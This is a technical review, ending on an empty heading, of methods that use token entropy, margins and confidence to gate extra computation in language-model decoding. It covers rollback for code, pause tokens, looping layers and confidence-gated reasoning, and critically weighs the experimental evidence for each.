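| Where the rollback goes | Wu and colleagues | Jiang, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding, no rollback | 23% | 26.7% |
| Start of the program | not in this test | 50.6% |
| Most uncertain line | 27% | 49.4% |
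| Reported error line | 33% | 51.2% |
| Error line first, then most uncertain line | 39% | 57.3% |

The last step isolates the signal, and the six-point difference that Wu and colleagues found there matches the earlier study. This agreement is reassuring because a single run on 164 tasks could easily be off by several points. But both results come from one older model on one benchmark of short functions, and newer models solve most of those tasks on the first attempt.

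Entropy alone is a poor guide to where to roll back. In the earlier study, returning to the most uncertain line did slightly worse than restarting the whole program. Checks, retries and penalties together added over 20 points regardless of the rollback location, and combining two locations added another six. Because there was no random-line control, those six points are an upper estimate of how much entropy helps by finding the right place.

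Wu and colleagues report that the full method still solves 37% without the 0.9 penalty, which is hard to explain. At a temperature of 0, a rollback without a penalty should reproduce the deleted text. Something else must have changed the output, and the paper doesn't describe it.

Token budgets also leave out the time spent running tests. Jiang, Dong and colleagues report that ROCODE used 13% more tokens than plain decoding but took twice as long, mostly because of the checks. Reading the probabilities takes little time by comparison. In the diagnostic runs of Wu and colleagues, calculating entropy took 4% of the running time on HumanEval and 2% on CodeForces2305.

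### How close the chosen line was to the error

Wu and colleagues logged each rollback in a further run with CodeLlama-7B. The uncertainty signal determined the location of 1,346 of 1,889 rollbacks on HumanEval (71%) and 951 of about 1,820 on CodeForces2305 (52%), although they describe it as a fallback.

Only 226 of those 1,346 had a reported error line to compare with, and in 86% of them the chosen line was within three lines of it. On CodeForces2305, 417 had a reported error line, and the chosen line was within three lines of it in 73%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random choice can also land near the error in a short program. If a five-line program fails on its last line, four of the five lines are within three lines of the error, so a random choice would score 80%. Programs also often crash on a different line from the one that contains the mistake.

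On CodeForces2305, 534 rollbacks had no error line, exactly the number of failures in which the program ran but gave a wrong answer. On HumanEval, there were 1,120 such rollbacks and 1,102 such failures. So the signal is probably most useful for wrong answers, where the failed test shows that something is wrong but not where. Wu and colleagues don't explain where their error-line baseline rolls back to in these cases. If it just rewrites the latest line, that would explain its 72 rollbacks per task.

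In the equal-budget run on HumanEval, replacing error-line rollback with the full method reduced the number of final programs with wrong answers from 110 to 76, but only 15 more programs were correct, and failures of other kinds rose from 1 to 20. After a rollback chosen by entropy, the next check passed 78% of the time on HumanEval, but that check covers only the program written so far and can pass while the original mistake remains.

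Uncertainty was also highest for syntax errors, where it is least useful because a parser already reports their location. Syntax errors had a mean uncertainty of 1.85, compared with 0.94 for undefined names and 0.70 for invalid values.

### Locating the error by other means

Going further back after repeated failures doesn't require token probabilities. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) translate programs from one language to another and run a compiler or type checker after each completed unit of code. After a failure, their software first rewrites the statement. If the same error persists, it rewrites the enclosing block, and then the function. It also adds the error message to the prompt, so the model has new information on each attempt.

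With Qwen3-4B and equal token limits, this rule raised the share of C-to-Rust translations that compiled from 72.3% to 82.0%, and the share of JavaScript-to-TypeScript translations that passed the type checks from 33.3% to 46.0%. The baseline rewrote whole programs using the same kind of error messages. Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues don't test an entropy rule in the same system, which would have been a useful comparison. Their rule also needs error messages that give a location, and a program that only returns a wrong answer doesn't produce one.

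In *SemGuard*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use a trained checker to address wrong answers. In their example, ROCODE had to balance a string of brackets. The mistake was on line 10, but ROCODE went back to line 3 and deleted correct code. They object that entropy measures how unsure a model is, not what caused the failure.

The checker is a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on pairs of nearly identical programs, one right and one wrong, cut off at the line where they diverge. It scores the program after each new line. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the software deletes that line and makes its first token less likely. The method needs no tests, and it produced about 20% fewer wrong-answer errors than ROCODE on a benchmark drawn from the same collection as the training data. But the checker adds knowledge learned from more than a hundred thousand labelled examples, much as a process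 reward model does.

### Looking ahead at uncertain tokens

Tests are not always available while a model is writing code. *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to prevent mistakes rather than repair them. When entropy exceeds a threshold, it takes the three most likely tokens, extends each by five tokens with greedy decoding, and keeps the token whose continuation has the highest average log-probability.

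The idea comes from a study by He, Liu and colleagues of 46 HumanEval tasks that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B failed. They marked where each program first departed in structure from the reference solution. Median entropy was 1.26 nats at those points and 0.03 elsewhere. About 87% of the points were at the start of a line, where a programmer also has many valid choices, so some of the difference may be due to position rather than error. AdaDec learned a threshold of 1.13 for this model, so it would miss almost half of the points.

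AdaDec's headline gain of 20.9 percentage points is for Qwen3-0.6B on MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP. The Qwen3 baselines there look faulty, since the 8B model solves 29% of the tasks while the 1.7B model solves 38%. He, Liu and colleagues mention that greedy decoding often fell into repetitive loops, and most of AdaDec's gain may come from breaking them. The five models built for code show smaller gains. The figures are average gains over greedy decoding in percentage points, and DevEval contains tasks from real software projects.

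| Benchmark | AdaDec | Beam search, width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| MBPP+ | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| DevEval | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Across all nine models, AdaDec paused at about 7% of tokens and added 0.75 seconds per HumanEval+ task, compared with 7.35 seconds for beam search. As with Entropy-Gated Branching, the evidence that the gate saves time is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Lowering the threshold for one small model made it pause nearly three times as often and reduced its score from 65.2% to 63.4%, a difference of three tasks. The paper did not test pauses at random positions.

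### Reasoning in the middle of a program

*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses token probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty at the start of each line of code. When uncertainty is high, the model writes several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate line, and the method keeps the line with the largest average margin. The paper compares entropy and margin as triggers for this reasoning on HumanEval and on MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems.

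| Model | HumanEval: none / entropy / margin | MHPP: none / entropy / margin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 48.1 / 55.5 / 56.1 | 24.7 / 26.2 / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.1 / 59.8 / 59.8 | 32.9 / 33.8 / 33.3 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 42.6 / 46.3 / 47.6 | 16.2 / 19.0 / 18.1 |

The two gates' results never differ by more than two problems, although the gates open in different places. The entropy gate worked best with a threshold of 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 is the maximum. As with EDEN, a choice between only two tokens never reaches that threshold, but the margin gate opens whenever the two are tied. The similar results suggest that having some extra reasoning matters more than exactly where it occurs.

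With a threshold below 0.1, the model reasoned on most lines, and its accuracy fell below that of the model without any reasoning. This is decent evidence for reasoning selectively. But the gated method samples several candidates while the plain model writes only one, so the gains in the table were not measured at equal compute.

A model can also learn when to pause and reason, without a rule based on its token probabilities. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to insert reasoning at any point in a program. The model solved 69.4% of a set of LeetCode problems, compared with 67.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With meaningless padding in place of the inserted reasoning, it solved 67.6%, so most of the small gain comes from the content of the reasoning.

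Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that the model tends to pause to reason where entropy is high. They compared the same positions with and without the pause, and found higher entropy in the following tokens when the model couldn't pause. This shows reasoning makes the next tokens more predictable. To show that the model pauses where it is uncertain, they would have to compare those positions with others in the same program.

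## Extra computation before an uncertain token is written

A system can also respond to an uncertain token by doing more computation before writing it. This needs only a single trace, because the system doesn't branch or delete text.

### Entropix and varentropy

Entropix, an open-source program from 2024, made this idea popular. Its developer, xjdr-alt, in *entropix*, wanted small open models to produce something like the extended reasoning of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by changing only how they choose tokens. Entropix reads two numbers at each position. One is token entropy, *H*. The other is varentropy, which measures how much surprisal varies among the possible tokens:

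$$v = \sum_i p_i\,(-\ln p_i - H)^2$$

Kellogg (2024), in *What is entropix doing?*, explains the four combinations and the action attached to each:

| Entropy | Varentropy | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Take the most likely token |
| High | Low | Insert a pause token or a phrase that prompts more reasoning |
| Low | High | Branch |
| High | High | Sample again |

Varentropy can distinguish between distributions with similar entropy. Fourteen equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2.64 nats and a varentropy of zero. A distribution with 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others has almost the same entropy, but a varentropy of 3.8.

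The documentation describes high varentropy as a sign of forks that could lead to very different destinations. But the formula uses only the probabilities at one position, so it can't show where each option leads. It also gives a varentropy of zero to a perfectly even choice between "add" and "subtract". The train problem has a varentropy of 0.20, and no choice between two tokens can exceed 0.44. A rule that branches only at high varentropy therefore misses the clearest forks.

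xjdr-alt wrote that "the initial eval results look incredible" but put no results in the repository. Kellogg (2024), in *Why is entropix important?*, an enthusiastic account, conceded that there was no paper. Durner, in *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"*, asked a developer who had run Entropix on a model with 360 million parameters whether the excitement was justified, and was told that it "definitely needs more testing". Kellogg later found that entropy and varentropy formed a clearer pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B Coder than in Llama 3.1 8B, but that concerned the shape of a plot, not accuracy. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025), which presents a similar method, left the comparison with Entropix to future work. No controlled test of Entropix seems to exist.

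### Pause tokens usually need training

A pause token is a meaningless token that gives the model an extra position at which to compute. The model can use the result when predicting later tokens. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* proves that such tokens let a model with a fixed number of layers compute functions it otherwise couldn't.

A model has to learn to use pause tokens. *Think before you speak* (Goyal et al., 2023) inserted them at random positions during pretraining and then added more after each question. Its one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when both pretraining and fine-tuning included pauses, though the reported gain on GSM8K was only one point. Entropix used models without such training, so there was little reason to expect a bare pause token to help.

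A gate that inserts a familiar word such as "wait" avoids that problem but could make the model repeat itself more. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 such words per response in 6,023 responses from reasoning models, and argues that they often keep a model repeating the same reasoning.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, inserted pauses into the worked solutions in the training data, one before each of the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They also tested random placement and a pause after every word, two controls that most work on gates lacks. The figures below are averages over two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

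| Where the pauses go | Phi-2 | Phi-3 Mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 35.3 | 57.8 | 49.5 |
| Random positions | 28.7 | 46.8 | 41.8 |
| After every word | 20.5 | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| After the question | 34.7 | 57.4 | 49.0 |
| Before low-probability tokens | 39.0 | 57.9 | 50.3 |

The placement of pauses clearly matters, but random pauses do so much worse than no pauses that they may have damaged the output itself. Phi-2, for example, solved no programming tasks with them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, pausing before uncertain tokens improves the score by 3.8 points for the oldest model and by less than one point for the other two.

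The benefit may come from changes in training rather than from extra computation at the moment of answering. The published training formula leaves out the prediction of the pause itself, so the model isn't taught to write pauses. Kim, Kim and Thorne attribute part of the gain to a stronger training signal on difficult tokens. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that pauses change what a model learns and retains. It reports gains of up to 6 points in mathematics with pauses placed at the boundaries between reasoning steps, without an uncertainty signal.

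### Running the top layers again

*Catch Your Breath* (2025) distinguishes two ways to add computation. Pause tokens make the computation wider by adding positions, while looping makes it deeper by passing the same position through the layers again.

Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, add depth to a finished model without any training. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 36 in a typical case, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The last hidden state determines the scores for the next token. Their method, EGLR, works as follows:

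1. The model computes the next-token probabilities as usual, and the software calculates their entropy.
2. If entropy is below the threshold, the model writes the most likely token.
3. Otherwise, the software mixes a little of the final hidden state into the state that first entered the top *L* layers, and runs those layers again.
4. It repeats this until the probabilities settle or it has done three repeats, and then writes the most likely token.

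The threshold is the 95th percentile of token entropy in an earlier greedy run with the same model and benchmark, capped at 2.5 nats, so that about 5% of tokens trigger the extra passes. Setting it doesn't require correct answers. But for Qwen3-8B, the entropy of an even split between two tokens was only just above the 80th percentile, so a 95th-percentile threshold would probably miss such ties in a similar model.

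If the model has *N* layers, the input to each repeat is

$$h_{\text{in}} = 0.8\,h^{(N-L)} + 0.2\,\hat h^{(N)}$$

where $h^{(N-L)}$ is the state that first entered the top layers and $\hat h^{(N)}$ is the latest final state, rescaled to the same length. The repeats stop when the new probabilities $p'$ differ from the previous ones $p$ by less than a small amount:

$$\sum_i p'_i \ln\frac{p'_i}{p_i} < 0.0005$$

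In the train problem, suppose a repeat changes the probabilities of "subtract" and "add" from 0.50 and 0.48 to 0.51 and 0.47. The sum of the squared changes is 0.0002, so the process stops and the model writes the wrong word. A change to 0.52 and 0.46 gives 0.0008 and leads to another repeat. The rule seldom ends the process early, since the average number of repeats is close to three in most tests.

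Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested eight models and varied *L* from 1 to 10. These are average percentages of correct answers over the eight models:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 77.0 | 55.8 |
| One EGLR trace, averaged over the ten values of *L* | 76.2 | 55.6 |
| Majority vote over the ten EGLR traces | 80.2 | 61.9 |

The extra passes do not improve accuracy in a single trace, and on GSM8K they lower the average for seven of the eight models. The improvement comes from the vote, which works because different values of *L* produce different solutions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that each value leads the model down a different path rather than a successively better one.

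Ordinary sampling also produces varied traces. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, a vote over ten traces sampled at different temperatures reached 72.6%, compared with 69.2% for a vote over the ten EGLR traces. Varying both temperature and *L* across ten traces raised this to 74.2%, but the gain over varying temperature alone is eight problems in a single run. EGLR's headline comparison is with beam search, the weaker baseline, which its vote beat in 11 of 12 comparisons at matched compute.

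The overhead for one trace is small in theory. With 5% of tokens triggering three repeats of 10 layers out of 36, the extra arithmetic is at most

$$0.05 \times 3 \times \frac{10}{36} \approx 4\%$$

Measured running time increased by 13% with one repeated layer and 26% with four, because the software didn't process the repeats in batches. The software also doesn't work with vLLM.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not vary the percentile, trigger the repeats at random, or apply them to every token, so it is unknown whether entropy is a good way to choose where to repeat. If the repeats mainly add variety, random places might work just as well.

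### When a second pass helps and when it hurts

The closest available test comparing looping on selected tokens with looping on every token uses models trained to loop. *Think-at-Hard* (Fu, You et al., 2025) trained small Qwen3 models to make a second pass on about 7% of tokens. A small added network uses the hidden states to select those tokens. It was trained on labels marking which tokens an ordinary model gets wrong on its first pass. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

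| Tokens that get a second pass | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.8 |
| All | 19.5 |
| Chosen by a network trained on first-pass mistakes | 35.9 |
| Chosen by a network trained on high-entropy tokens | 26.9 |

Looping on every token did much worse than not looping at all. In another looped model, the second pass corrected 8.7% of token predictions but changed another 2.1% from right to wrong. These results are good evidence for looping only on selected tokens.

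The results from Fu, You and colleagues are also evidence against using entropy to choose which tokens get a second pass. Tokens that the ordinary model got wrong had more than five times the entropy of the others, yet training on entropy labels gave a lower score than having no second pass. Perhaps a second pass on an uncertain but correct prediction does more harm than the average figures suggest. They did not test fully random labels, but when they flipped 10% of the labels at random for a larger model, its average score fell from 52.8 to 50.9, still above the 47.8 from ordinary fine-tuning.

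As with pause tokens, much of the gain comes from training. The model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 51.3 over nine benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for the standard version. With the second pass switched off, it still averaged 49.6, so extra computation during generation accounts for 1.7 of the 3.8 points. The second pass required about 5% more arithmetic, but generation took 43% longer in a timed test.

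### Subtracting a confused prediction

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, keep the model as it is and change the scores at uncertain tokens. Their software runs the model on two versions of the text. One is the real trace. In the other, a meaningless placeholder replaces each word that the model wrote with high confidence, which makes the next token harder to predict. When confidence at a token is low relative to a window of recent tokens, the software combines the two sets of scores:

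$$z_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{main}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $z_{\text{main}}$ comes from the real trace, $z_{\text{ref}}$ from the masked one, and α sets the strength of the correction. At all other tokens, the model uses its usual scores.

Suppose that in the train problem the model has already written, with confidence, that the trains move in opposite directions. Without those words, "add" becomes less likely. With α at 0.5, the calculation might look like this:

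| Token | Main score | Reference score | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtract | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.45 |
| add | 3.96 | 3.50 | 4.19 | 0.54 |
| multiply | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

"Add" becomes the top-ranked token because it depends more on the earlier reasoning. But if that reasoning is wrong, the method favors tokens that follow from the mistake.

The method uses DeepConf's "token confidence" to decide when to do extra computation, but this measure can be very high even when two tokens split nearly all the probability evenly. The method would then do no extra computation and would replace the chosen word with a placeholder in the reference text.

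Tang and colleagues sampled eight traces per problem and report the average accuracy of a single trace across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. The middle column gives results for an earlier method that intervenes at high-entropy tokens.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Earlier entropy method | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.7 |
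| Qwen3-14B | 67.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Subtraction beats ordinary sampling in all 12 combinations of model and contest, which is more consistent than most results for uncertainty gates. It also shortens the answers on both AIME exams.

The reported AIME 2025 gains are probably too high, though, because each model's score is the best from four threshold settings tried on that same exam. The average gain is 4.3 points with each model's best setting and 2.7 points across all four settings.

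Part of the effect may come from a lower temperature. If the masked text gave every token the same score, the formula would multiply the main scores by 1 + α and change nothing else. With α at 0.5, that equals lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.4 at uncertain tokens. Ko and colleagues' results suggest that lowering the temperature alone might help, while those of Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest the opposite. A run that only lowered the temperature at the same positions would show whether this explains part of the effect, but the main experiments don't include one. They also don't include runs with the subtraction applied at random positions or at every token.

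Tang and colleagues' claim that the overhead is negligible is doubtful. The masked version must include every new token, and adding each one takes a pass through the model even when no correction follows. This roughly doubles the arithmetic, although a GPU can process the two versions together. For the main experiments, they report answer lengths but no running times.

### Choosing a token by what follows it

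EGLR and subtraction both choose a token before the model has processed it as part of the text. In *Efficient and Trainable Language Model Test-Time Scaling via Local Branch Routing*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) have the model process each candidate first. Their main version samples three candidates for the next token and runs the model on each. A small network called a router compares the three resulting hidden states and picks one candidate. The software discards the others and repeats the process at the next position. A deeper version also samples three continuations of each candidate, so the model processes up to nine new tokens for each one written.

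Local Branch Routing has no uncertainty threshold, but sampling the candidates has a similar effect. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, all three candidates are the same 97% of the time, and the router's choice makes no difference. The method therefore rarely corrects a confident error. In the train problem, at least one of the three candidates is "add" 86% of the time. A perfect router would write "add" that often, compared with 48% for ordinary sampling or a router that chose at random.

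Yin and colleagues tested whether reading a candidate token adds information to a model's hidden state. In their artificial task, a model must find a path through a network of numbered points, writing each number in binary. At each fork, they tried to predict the final destination from the hidden state. The state after the correct digit predicted it much better than the state before any digit, so reading the token did add information in this task. The states after right and wrong digits were also clearly different. Ordinary step-by-step generation reached the right destination 91.4% of the time, and routing raised this to 96.7%. However, the router had learned from the correct path at each fork, which real problems don't supply.

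For mathematics, they trained the model and the router together with reinforcement learning, using only the correctness of final answers. These are average single-attempt scores on six benchmarks for two DeepSeek models:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Blending three candidates into one input | 31.4 | 41.6 |
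| Routing, one token ahead | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| Routing, two tokens ahead | 37.5 | 49.2 |

These are the largest gains of any method in this group. The method in the third row is a helpful control because it also samples three candidates at each step but merges them before the model continues. It does considerably worse, so sampling three candidates is not enough by itself. A router that scores each candidate separately also does worse than one that compares them.

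The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, since routing processes up to three or nine tokens for each one it writes. All methods were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, which is short for reasoning models. Even the small models of Fu, You and colleagues averaged about 7,000 tokens or more on AIME 2025. If routing leads to shorter solutions, part of its gain may come from finishing within the limit. Yin and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

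They also don't test a router that sees only the candidates' probabilities. Such a test would show how much of the gain comes from looking ahead and how much from training a selector. AdaDec, the method for code, looks further ahead but ranks continuations by probability, and its gains were modest. The two methods differ in too many other ways to say whether the trained router explains the difference in gains.

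Looking only one or two tokens ahead may be enough to tell a promising digit or operator from a poor one, but the consequences of a wrong approach may not appear for hundreds of tokens. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a learned trigger for deeper search. A router trained on final answers in effect estimates, with less computation, what the Phi-4 researchers measured by resampling, but Yin and colleagues don't check how closely the two agree.

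## Confidence as a test of whether to reason, and for how long

The gates described so far act inside a trace, but a gate can also control whether the model reasons about a question at all. The model first answers directly, then writes out its reasoning only if its confidence in that answer is low. This could save many tokens, because a direct answer takes a few and a reasoned one takes hundreds or thousands.

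### Four signals for a direct answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, call this confidence-gated chain of thought. They compare four signals that need no training and no repeated sampling:

- Stated confidence: the model writes a probability between 0 and 1 after its answer.
- Perplexity: the software computes how surprising the model found its own answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
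- P(True): a second prompt asks the model whether its answer is (A) true or (B) false, and the signal is the probability of "A".
- Margin: the gap between the two most likely tokens.

For an answer of *T* tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

and a high value means low confidence. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, this is just one divided by the token's probability. When two options hold nearly all the probability, perplexity and margin therefore rank questions in the same order, and in the results they mostly succeed and fail together.

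The tests cover three models and about 10,000 questions from seven benchmarks: two on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA), a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA, and two on verbal reasoning (LSAT questions and MuSR). Lewis-Lim and colleagues include both a random gate and a perfect one, which few studies of gates do. A random gate that sends a share *r* of the questions to reasoning has an expected accuracy of

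$$A_r = (1-r)\,A_{\text{direct}} + r\,A_{\text{reasoned}}$$

The perfect gate triggers reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong.

### Results against random and perfect gates

To imitate real use, they chose each threshold on a tenth of the questions and applied it to the rest. They picked the one that used the fewest tokens while staying within one point of the accuracy of always reasoning. In the table, "tokens saved" is a share of the tokens that reasoning adds to a direct answer. The last column shows the result of the formula above at the same rate of reasoning.

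| Model and gate | Accuracy | Questions reasoned | Tokens saved | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, always reasoning | 79.9% | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 79.1% | 68% | 13% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, perfect gate | 85.0% | 46% | 39% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, always reasoning | 83.8% | 100% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B, margin | 83.8% | 100% | 0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 82.8% | 74% | 19% | 79.6% |
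| Qwen3-32B, perfect gate | 87.9% | 32% | 51% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, always reasoning | 79.1% | 100% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, margin | 79.1% | 100% | 0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 78.4% | 91% | 7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, perfect gate | 83.8% | 42% | 45% | 66.8% |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the margin gate is more than seven points better than a random gate that reasons equally often, so the margin does help identify questions that benefit from reasoning. It is useless at this tolerance with both Qwen3 models, because their margins fall in a narrow range and the calibrated threshold sent every question to reasoning. P(True) is the best signal for Qwen3-32B but is often worse than random for GPT-OSS-20B. Stated confidence saves almost no reasoning with any of the three models. A developer can't know which signal to use without testing the candidates on the model in question.

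Savings also vary by task. On MMLU, StrategyQA and MuSR, the two larger models could do as well as they did when always reasoning, with 30% to 50% fewer tokens, although the thresholds were chosen using the full set of scores. On GSM8K, few tokens can be saved because the direct answers are usually wrong. More could be saved on GPQA, but the signals are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

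All of these are savings at slightly lower or equal accuracy. Only the perfect gate clearly raises accuracy, by four to five points.

### One hundred questions and a threshold

This example uses rounded figures for GPT-OSS-20B. Suppose the gate accepts a direct answer if the margin between the probabilities of the top two options is at least 0.8. When the model gives those options 0.93 and 0.04, the margin is 0.89 and the gate accepts the answer. When it gives them 0.55 and 0.38, the margin is 0.17 and the model reasons.

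The direct answer is right on 54 of 100 questions. The gate accepts 32 direct answers, of which 27 are right, and reasoning would have corrected only one of the other five. The other 68 questions go to reasoning, which corrects 30 of the 41 wrong answers but changes five of the 27 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 22. The final score is 27 + 30 + 22 = 79.

Reasoning on every question scores 80, and reasoning on a random 68 scores about 72. The perfect gate scores 85 because it never triggers reasoning on a question the model already gets right. The margin gate triggers reasoning on nearly all of the five questions that the model gets right only without it, presumably because the model had low confidence in those answers. The perfect gate still triggers reasoning on 15 questions that the model gets wrong either way. A gate that also skipped these would use reasoning on only 31.

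The margin gate skips reasoning on 32% of questions but saves only 13% of the tokens, because the skipped questions would have taken about 200 tokens of reasoning each, while the others take about 600. Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize their result as 25% to 30% less reasoning, which is true of the number of questions the model reasons about but overstates the saving in computation.

### Doubtful answers that reasoning doesn't fix

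*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on 8,359 multiple-choice decisions, from sorting customer requests to chess puzzles. It used the probability of the most likely option, averaged over different orderings of the options. The averaging matters because a margin from a single ordering partly depends on where an option appears in the list. Without averaging, reordering the options could change Qwen3.5-27B's top choice on 37.5% of the decisions.

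The target, set before the runs, was to reason on at most half the questions while losing no more than 1.5 points of accuracy compared with constant reasoning. All four models stayed within the accuracy limit but reasoned on more than half the questions. Qwen3.5-27B scored 62.2% with direct answers, 82.7% with constant reasoning and 81.6% with the gate, which triggered reasoning on 62% of decisions and used 81% as many tokens as constant reasoning. A gate that triggered reasoning at random at the same rate would score about 75%.

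Low confidence shows where a direct answer is likely to be wrong, but the gate's decision should depend on whether reasoning would correct it. On the chess puzzles, the gate sent 98% of the decisions to reasoning, and accuracy rose only from 40% to 46%. On a scale where random gating scores 0 and a perfect gate scores 1, confidence scored 0.44 for this model. Asking the model beforehand whether the question could be settled at a glance scored 0.49. That prompt also beat confidence on two of the other three models and tied with it on the third.

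A confidence gate can still help someone who wants to limit errors. Ding and colleagues used a statistical test on labelled examples to choose a threshold meant to keep errors among the accepted answers below 5%. With that threshold, Qwen3.5-27B could make a quarter of the decisions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%, but Qwen3.5-9B could make none directly.

*System Switch* (2026) tests fast decision models in games. It likewise finds that handing over a model's least confident decisions beats handing over random ones only when the model's confidence is informative, which it wasn't for two of the most accurate untrained models.

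### Stopping once confidence is high

The reverse gate lets the model start reasoning and ends it when confidence is high, whereas DeepConf ends traces whose confidence is low. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that in over half of the correct solutions they examined, the right answer appeared before the final step, so later text could have been cut. In one case, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. But recognizing that the first appearance was correct requires an answer key. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a sharp change that a gate could try to detect, from an uncertain phase to a confident one in which answers are mostly stable and correct.

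Ding and colleagues tried this on the questions that their first gate had sent to reasoning. Their software interrupted the model at fixed points, read its probabilities for the answer options, and ended the reasoning if one was high enough. With Qwen3.5-27B, this cut token use from 81% to 72% of what reasoning on every question would take, and accuracy stayed at 81.6%. With Qwen3.8-27B, which writes much shorter traces, token use fell only from 86% to 85%. An earlier method, *HALT-CoT*, stops reasoning when the entropy over possible answers is low. It reportedly uses 15% to 30% fewer tokens than full reasoning, with accuracy within 0.4 points.

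In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) use the entropy of the reasoning to decide whether the model should continue. (A different paper with the same main title, by Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), uses the model's own assessment of its confidence.) The model writes a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens and keeps its answer if the average token entropy is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it refines the answer in up to three more rounds with the same token limit. The threshold is the average entropy of correct first attempts, which they estimate from as few as five to ten examples. It must be set separately for each model and benchmark. On AIME 2024 it was 0.24 bits for Qwen3-30B and 0.72 bits for GPT-OSS-20B.

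The reported savings are 27% to 51%, with no loss of accuracy, for three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. But these percentages appear to be shares of questions stopped early, not of tokens saved. The AIME figures all correspond to whole problems (36.7% is 11 out of 30), and 50.5% on GPQA is 100 out of 198. Stopping after the first of four equal rounds saves three quarters of a question's tokens, so stopping 40% of questions would save 30% of all tokens. The threshold also guarantees a saving of roughly this size, because about half of all correct attempts will fall below the average for correct attempts.

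The evaluation doesn't compare the entropy rule with random stopping, which would be hard to beat because the later rounds add so little. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B improves from 80% after one round to 86.7% after four. Stopping a random 40% of the problems after one round would lose 2.7 points on average, which is less than one problem. In eight of the nine combinations, random stopping at the reported rate would lose between 1.2 and 3.5 points. Only Qwen3-30B on GPQA, with an expected loss of about 7 points, leaves the entropy rule much room to do better than random stopping.

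The reported lack of any loss is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same rule lowers GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 by two points and saves 24% rather than 43% for Qwen3-30B. One passage describes scoring the stopped questions by their answers after all four rounds, which would hide any harm from stopping.

The signal does seem to carry information. Wrong first attempts had clearly higher entropy than right ones for all three models. Part of that difference must come from hard questions having higher entropy throughout, which helps here because the gate chooses between questions. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, whose right and wrong attempts on GPQA had almost the same entropy (0.242 and 0.255 bits). Sharma and Chopra conclude that reinforcement learning creates the signal, but one model without the signal is weak evidence for that.

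Huang, Xia and colleagues report higher accuracy and shorter traces using a form of beam search over four partial traces, ranked by average log-probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 7B DeepSeek model reached 92% accuracy with answers averaging 2,609 tokens, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens for ordinary sampling. The final answer is shorter, but developing four traces takes more computation than writing one. A fair baseline would be a vote over about three ordinary traces.

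### Suppressing "wait" in a confident model

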